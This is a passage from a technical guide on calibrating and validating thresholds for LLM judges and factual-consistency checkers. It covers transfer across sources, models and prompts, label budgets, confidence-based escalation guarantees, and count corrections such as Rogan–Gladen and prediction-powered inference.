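A checker can have a good average accuracy and still perform very differently from one source to another. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested checkers at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on 14 data sets from LLM-AggreFact. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and the specialised model Bespoke-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on half of the data sets, each checker's sensitivity and specificity differed by more than 20 points. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones, while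 Bespoke-7B had nearly the opposite result.

Godbole and Jia then tested whether a threshold carries over from one text generator to another. They tuned Bespoke-7B's threshold on one language model's outputs and applied it to the outputs of five others on the same task, to estimate what share of each model's claims people would call unsupported. They tried two thresholds, one that made the estimated share match the human share on the tuning data and one that maximised balanced accuracy. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

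| Task | Fixed at 0.5 | Tuned to match the share | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN/DM articles | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The researchers tested on outputs from models they hadn't used for tuning, so tuning on the evaluation data didn't inflate any of these figures. Choosing the threshold to match the share of unsupported claims worked for every task, while maximising balanced accuracy made the estimates worse than no tuning. The worse estimates are probably due more to the choice of measure than to the change of generator. When unsupported claims are rare, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy also flags many supported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported and a checker flags 80% of those and 15% of the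 rest, it estimates the unsupported share at 18%.

Tuning on outputs with very few unsupported claims makes this worse. When the researchers tuned for balanced accuracy on GPT-3.5's outputs, which had the fewest, the average error on the CNN/DM summaries rose to 37.0 points. When they matched the share on the same outputs instead, the error was 2.3 points.

### When the scores themselves transfer badly

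Sometimes no threshold works on a new source. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) compares automatic scorers on four sources from AttributionBench, a collection of texts with labels for whether the cited evidence supports them. One specialised scorer had an AUC of 0.90 on its best source and 0.53 on its worst. At 0.53, the scorer barely separates positives from negatives, so re-tuning the threshold would help very little. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to give scores, had AUCs from 0.73 to 0.92. It was more stable but cost about 100 times as much, and it failed to return a valid score for 15% of the items.

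A threshold can carry over reasonably well to new data if the scores still separate the classes. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes thresholds chosen on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, to keep errors below a target rate. On a second benchmark, FactScore, the same thresholds kept errors broadly in line with the targets, though less well than on LongFact. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that moving a threshold to another scorer worked substantially worse than moving it to another data set, because the scorers spread their scores differently.

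### When only the base rate changes

F1 and kappa also depend on the share of positives, as the two batches of refund messages showed. The GPT-4.1 judge that Kim and colleagues tuned on 100 pairs had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of 0.754, with 39% positives. In the table, those two rates stay fixed and only the share of positives changes.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
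| 70% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 39% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

At a base rate of 10%, 1,000 pairs contain 100 positives, of which the judge finds about 97. It also labels about 221 of the 900 negatives as "yes", so more than two thirds of its "yes" labels are wrong. Youden's J stays at 0.73 in every row. An analyst who sees F1 drop on a new source should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity between the old and new sources before concluding that the judge got worse.

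*Just Ask Jev* (2026) used its model, Jev, to detect unsupported statements in conversations. Jev ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.976, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.522. The data set had only 12 positives.

Re-tuning the threshold can recover some of a fall like this. In the two-bell-curve model with a good score, the best F1 at a base rate of 39% is 0.81. If the base rate drops to 10% and the threshold stays the same, F1 falls to 0.52. Re-tuning raises it to 0.61, so about two thirds of the fall comes from positives being rarer, and no change of threshold can recover it.

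If the scores are calibrated, the analyst can correct them for a new base rate without labelling items for a new search. Let b be the old base rate and b′ the new one, and let the odds be p / (1 − p). Then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Correcting for a drop in the base rate from 39% to 10% lowers an item's probability from 0.70 to 0.29. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probabilities corresponds to 0.85 on the old ones. The correction assumes that positives and negatives each score as they did before. That may hold for the same kind of message in a quieter month, but it is less plausible after a move from emails to chats.

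### When the model or the prompt changes

Replacing the model can shift all the scores even if the texts and instructions stay the same. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that scores how well a step in a proposed treatment matches a reference step. The researchers had people label a sample of matches, then looked for a range of thresholds where F1 was high and stable. They chose 0.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, although both prompts contained the same scoring criteria. Average scores from Lyu and Thompson's judges differed by up to several points on a nine-point scale.

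In *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests LLM judges of serial drama, swapping the judge model also changed both the scores and the ranking of the set-ups under test. The rankings barely agreed, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.39. But some of these estimates used only 25 pairs of texts, so chance could account for much of the disagreement.

A new prompt can have a similar effect on the same model. In DEEP's tests of GPT-4 Turbo on the XSum summaries, two prompts had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 69.1% and 66.8%. With the first, the model accepted 83% of the consistent summaries and rejected 55% of the inconsistent ones. With the second, which included an instruction to reject a summary for any discrepancy, however minor, it accepted 53% and rejected 80%. Overall, the first prompt led it to label about 64% of the summaries consistent, and the second about 37%. These prompts ask for a yes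 or no, so their wording affects how strict the model is, as a threshold would. By contrast, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo under either prompt changed the share of consistent summaries accepted by only 1 or 2 points.

A threshold therefore applies only to the combination of model version, prompt and scale it was tuned with. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the user may not notice that the combination has changed. Regularly rescoring the same few hundred saved texts is a simple safeguard. Since the texts stay the same, a shift in the distribution of scores that is larger than the normal variation between runs means the model has changed.

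### When to re-tune, and with how many labels

A new model or prompt usually requires no new human labels. The old labels describe the texts, so the shop can rescore the texts it already has, choose a new threshold on the tuning set and measure agreement on the test set. This takes one LLM call per text. After comparing many versions this way, the shop needs a fresh test set.

If the shop has few labels, it can instead choose the threshold that gives the same share of yes labels as the old model. Suppose the old model labelled 17% of 10,000 unlabelled messages yes. The shop scores the same messages with the new model and sets the threshold so that 17% are yes again. With so many messages, this adds almost no selection loss. But it carries over any error in the old share, so the shop should check the result against its labels.

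A new source requires new labels, which the shop should first use to measure how well the old threshold works. A random sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 points at 85% accuracy. If agreement is good enough, the shop can keep the threshold. Otherwise, it can use the same labels to estimate by cross-validation how well a new threshold would work. Fifty labels are enough to detect a badly misplaced threshold, such as SummaC-Conv's on XSum, but if the threshold is only slightly off, retuning it on so few labels loses too much accuracy to be worthwhile. If positives are rare, the sample has to be larger.

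*Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a gain from tuning the threshold can be hard to confirm. Four LLMs used metadata to decide which of 1,047 videos to keep. The researchers compared each model's own decision, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, with a threshold chosen by cross-validation. They kept videos from the same search query in the same fold.

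| Model | F1 at 0.5 | F1 tuned | 95% interval for the change in F1 | Recall at 0.5 | Recall tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-36B | 0.442 | 0.435 | −0.055 to +0.041 | 0.851 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.373 | 0.401 | +0.003 to +0.051 | 0.961 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.322 | 0.370 | −0.001 to +0.102 | 0.838 | 0.526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.328 | 0.388 | +0.006 to +0.103 | 0.935 | 0.604 |

Even with more than a thousand labels, only two of the four intervals exclude zero, both narrowly. The recall figures imply about 154 positives, which helps explain the wide intervals. Tuning also lowered recall by 10 to 33 points. Someone who plans to check the selected videos by hand might reasonably prefer the default threshold, because they can remove a bad video but won't see a good one that the model discarded.

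Labels go further if the shop wants to compare the old threshold with one specific alternative, such as the threshold that matches an expected base rate. The two thresholds disagree only about messages that score between them, so only those need labels. Let f be the share of all messages in that range, which the shop can count without labels, and p the share of positives among them. Lowering the threshold then changes accuracy by

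f × (2p − 1)

Suppose 10% of chat messages score from 60 to 69, and the shop labels 40 of these at random. If 28 are refund requests, lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 raises accuracy by 0.10 × (2 × 0.70 − 1), or 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A random sample of all chats would need around 400 labels to include 40 messages from this range. For measures other than accuracy, the shop can lower the threshold if the share of refund requests in this range is above the measure's break-even probability. The shop has to choose the alternative threshold before it sees these labels, since trying several ranges and keeping the best would again inflate the estimated gain.

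## Can a threshold come with a guarantee, and what do its errors do to a count?

A team that needs assurance about new items can let the LLM judge answer only when it is confident and leave the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) developed this approach for judges that pick the better of two texts. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with humans on the items the judge answers, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then uses a set of human-labelled items to set how confident the judge must be to answer.

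The threshold in this method applies to the judge's confidence in its answer, whether that answer is yes or no. It determines which items the judge answers but does not change the answers.

### Testing from the strictest threshold down

1. Before comparing any answers with human labels, list the confidence thresholds to test, from the strictest to the loosest.
2. At the first threshold, count the items the judge would answer and how often it disagrees with people on them.
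3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement. This is the highest rate that would still have at least a 10% chance of producing so few disagreements.
4. If the bound is 10% or less, the threshold passes. Move to the next one.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the shop has 500 labelled messages, half of them refund requests.

| Confidence threshold | Messages answered | Disagreements | Measured rate | Upper bound | Result |
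|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | passes |
| 90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | passes |
| 85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% | fails |
| 80 | 360 | 35 | 9.7% | 12.0% | not tested |

The shop uses 90, so the judge answers 40% of the messages. At 85 the measured disagreement is below 10%, but a threshold with a true rate of 10% would produce a measured rate this low or lower 14% of the time, which is more risk than the shop accepts. If the shop had taken the loosest threshold with a measured rate under 10%, it would have used 80, and the judge would have answered 72% of the messages. But a threshold with a true rate slightly above 10% has nearly an even chance of producing a measured rate below 10%.

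### Why the fixed order accounts for the search

A threshold is bad here if its true disagreement is above 10%. The shop can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on its list passes its test. Which one comes first depends on the judge and the messages, and the sample of labels can't change it. The chance of ending up with a bad threshold is therefore no more than the chance that this one test is wrong, which is at most 10% however long the list is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Learn then Test* for any measure of error that has a valid test at each threshold.

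If the shop tested every threshold and used any that passed, each bad threshold would have its own chance of passing. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. With 20 bad thresholds and a 10% risk for each, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their items, so their tests are not independent and the real figure is lower. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, each test is allowed a risk of only 0.5%, and no threshold in the table would pass.

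The guarantee holds for all the passing thresholds at once, so the shop can choose between 95 and 90 for any other reason, even one based on the same labels.

The shop can test the thresholds in any order it fixes before seeing the labels, but a poor order or too strict a starting point stops the test early. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 answered items to pass, because 0.9^22 is just under 10%. If only ten items reach the first threshold, the test fails at once. The shop can use unlabelled messages to find a starting point with enough items. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with the 10% divided among them.

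The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new items are independent draws from the same source, so it no longer holds if the shop moves from emails to chats. It also covers the answered items only as a group, so when positives are rare, a judge that always answers no can still meet the target.

When positives are rare, the shop can guarantee a minimum sensitivity instead. It runs the same test on only the items that people labeled positive, counts misses as errors, and starts from the lowest score threshold, which misses the fewest. This takes more positives than many evaluations have. With eight positives and no misses, as at a threshold of 30 in the earlier 20-item example, the highest sensitivity the test can guarantee at 10% risk is 75%. Guaranteeing 95% at the same risk takes at least 45 positives, even with no misses.

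### What the guarantee costs

Jung and colleagues tested their method on pairs of summaries from the TL;DR data set, with a target of 90% agreement. They set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their full system is a cascade, in which a cheap judge passes its low-confidence items to a stronger one. They used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo, and the three shared the 10% risk.

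| Rule | Items answered | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stated target used as the threshold (0.90) | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loosest threshold with measured agreement above 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-order tests | 55.7% | 90.8% |

People would still have to label 44% of the pairs, and these are the harder ones. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of chat answers, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the cascade left to people, and 90% on the items it answered.

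These judges are now old, and later tests are less reassuring. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own confidence with a small neural network, trained on about 3,000 extra examples per data set to rank items by how likely people are to agree with the judge. The table shows results for a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, with a target of 85% agreement and, again, a 10% risk.

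| Data set | Items answered | Runs that met the target | With Jung and colleagues' confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.4% | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.4% | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| TL;DR | 47.6% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.9% | 51.6% | 46.9% |

The new measure did better everywhere, but it was still well short of 90% on two of the four data sets. With a second cascade, it fell short on all four.

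Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise with human agreement. But by the argument above, that should only make a fixed-order test stop early and leave more items to people. Some runs miss the target by chance because each measures agreement on a limited number of test items, but chance alone can hardly explain a rate of 51.6%. The procedure may have continued past an early failure, in which case it would need confidence and agreement to rise together. A team that relies on such a guarantee should check it on its own test set.

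The problem grows when a judge picks the best of many answers, because it has to spread its probability over all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first cuts the list to a few candidates that very probably include the one people prefer, then lets the judge choose or abstain. With ten candidates and an 81% target, this method met the target in 90% to 97% of runs, compared with 48% to 79% for a single-stage test. For yes-or-no questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search the web before abstaining, which could leave fewer items for people to judge.

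### Correcting a count

The items a confident judge answers are not a random sample, so the shop can't use them alone to estimate what share of all its messages ask for a refund. For that it needs a label for every message, and the threshold's errors then distort the count:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

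true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The judge that Kim and colleagues tuned on 100 pairs had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of 0.754, so J is 0.728. It accepted 44.1% of GPT-4.1's answers, which gives a corrected rate of (0.441 + 0.754 − 1) / 0.728, or about 27%.

With these error rates, false positives and misses cancel out when the true rate is 90%, and the raw count is too high whenever the true rate is lower. Setting the threshold so that the LLM labels the same share of items positive as the humans did makes the errors cancel out at the tuning set's base rate. Raw counts are then right for data with that base rate, and get worse as the base rate moves away from it.

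The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. If the judge's true specificity is 0.70 instead of 0.754, the corrected rate is 21% instead of 27%. Kim and colleagues measured both error rates on the pairs they used to choose the threshold, so both are probably too high. For small overstatements, the resulting error in the corrected rate is about

[(1 − true rate) × overstatement of specificity − true rate × overstatement of sensitivity] / J

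The two overstatements partly cancel. In this example, each point of overstated specificity adds 1.0 points to the corrected rate, and each point of overstated sensitivity subtracts 0.4. Analysts can avoid the problem by measuring the error rates on a test set or on the pooled labels from cross-validation.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a second method, which doesn't use sensitivity and specificity. It measures the difference between the judge's rate and the humans' rate on the labelled items, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on everything else. On the 100 pairs, the judge labelled 53% as matches and the experts labelled 39%, a difference of 14 points, so PPI corrects 44.1% to 30%. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

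| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 44% | 43% to 46% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 27% | 14% to 37% |
| PPI | 30% | 23% to 38% |
| PPI++ | 33% | 26% to 40% |

These intervals assume that the threshold was fixed in advance and that the 100 pairs are a random sample, and neither is true here. Even so, the corrected intervals are many times wider than the raw one, because they include the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels. For Rogan–Gladen, more than 90% of the variance comes from estimating specificity on 61 non-matches. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more pairs with whichever human label, match or non-match, adds most to the uncertainty.

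All three corrections start from the experts' 39% and adjust it because the judge's rate was 8.9 points lower on the benchmark than on the labelled pairs. Rogan–Gladen multiplies this difference by 1/J (1.37), PPI by 1, and PPI++ by 0.70. The best multiplier depends on why the judge's rate differs between the two sets.

If the labelled items are a random sample of the items being counted, the difference is due to chance, and a small multiplier keeps that random variation out of the estimate. For this case, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen also had more bias in small samples.

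Rogan–Gladen is the right correction when the true rate differs between the two sets but the judge's error rates don't. Suppose the true rate falls from 39% to 10%. The judge's rate falls to 32%, which Rogan–Gladen corrects to 10% and PPI to 18%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But error rates often also change from one source to another, as Godbole and Jia found for factual-consistency checkers. Neither correction is safe then. Labelling a random sample of the items to be counted and using PPI++ avoids the problem.

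When comparing models, a team can save labels by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. In biology, Mistral Large as the judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing error rates there produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The error grows as J falls, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J. With a J of 0.09, each point of difference in the judge's rate becomes about 11 points in the corrected rate. Fiedler advises reporting J separately for each model, with an interval, before trusting any corrected comparison. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed reliable even when J was low.

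### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge can label millions of items, but the corrections still depend on the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much a judge can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, both coded as 0 or 1. Even with unlimited judge labels, an unbiased estimate still needs at least

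(1 − ρ²) × the number of human labels needed without a judge

Kim and colleagues' judge has a ρ of 0.71 and a ρ² of 0.51 on the tuning pairs, so it could save about half the human labels.

Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the new model answers correctly, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half the labels. The result covers yes-or-no labels and methods that use no information about individual questions, and a slightly weaker version holds for graded scores. In experiments on two benchmarks, savings above one half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

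The same limit applies to counting anything rare, since swapping yes and no leaves ρ² unchanged. In the shop's first batch of messages, the LLM agreed with staff 89% of the time, and 90% of the messages were not refund requests. Agreement is below the share of the more common label, so ρ² can be at most one half. Here ρ² is 0.31, so the LLM can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 31%.

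High agreement doesn't limit the bias much either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can misstate a rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. Kim and colleagues' judge agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs, so the rate it reported could have been off by up to 16 points. It was off by 14 because nearly all the judge's errors were false positives.

### What threshold-free measures add

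The AUC (area under the ROC curve) depends only on how the scores rank positives against negatives, so tuning a threshold doesn't inflate it, though picking the best of ten prompts by AUC still does. It also stays the same if the scores shift or the base rate changes, as long as positives and negatives keep their order. These properties make it useful for comparing scorers before choosing a threshold, and for checking whether a new threshold could reverse a drop in agreement on new data.

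But the same scores can give very different labels at different thresholds. In the 20-item example, AUC is 0.88, while kappa ranges from 0 to 0.57 depending on the threshold. AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A moderator who can tolerate wrongly flagging 1% of harmless posts gains nothing from a scorer that separates harmful from harmless posts well only at thresholds that flag half of the harmless ones.

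Experiments by Jin and colleagues show that AUC can reveal little about performance at a threshold. They used AUC to measure how well confidence separated the items on which Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people from those on which it did not. It was almost the same on three data sets, at 0.71 on AlpacaEval, 0.71 on HH-RLHF and 0.70 on TL;DR. Yet the cascade with this model as its middle judge met its target in 95%, 52% and 79% of runs, respectively. Those rates also depend on the other two judges and the difficulty of each data set, and AUC for one judge does not capture either. A study that will use yes-or-no labels therefore still has to test the labels themselves.
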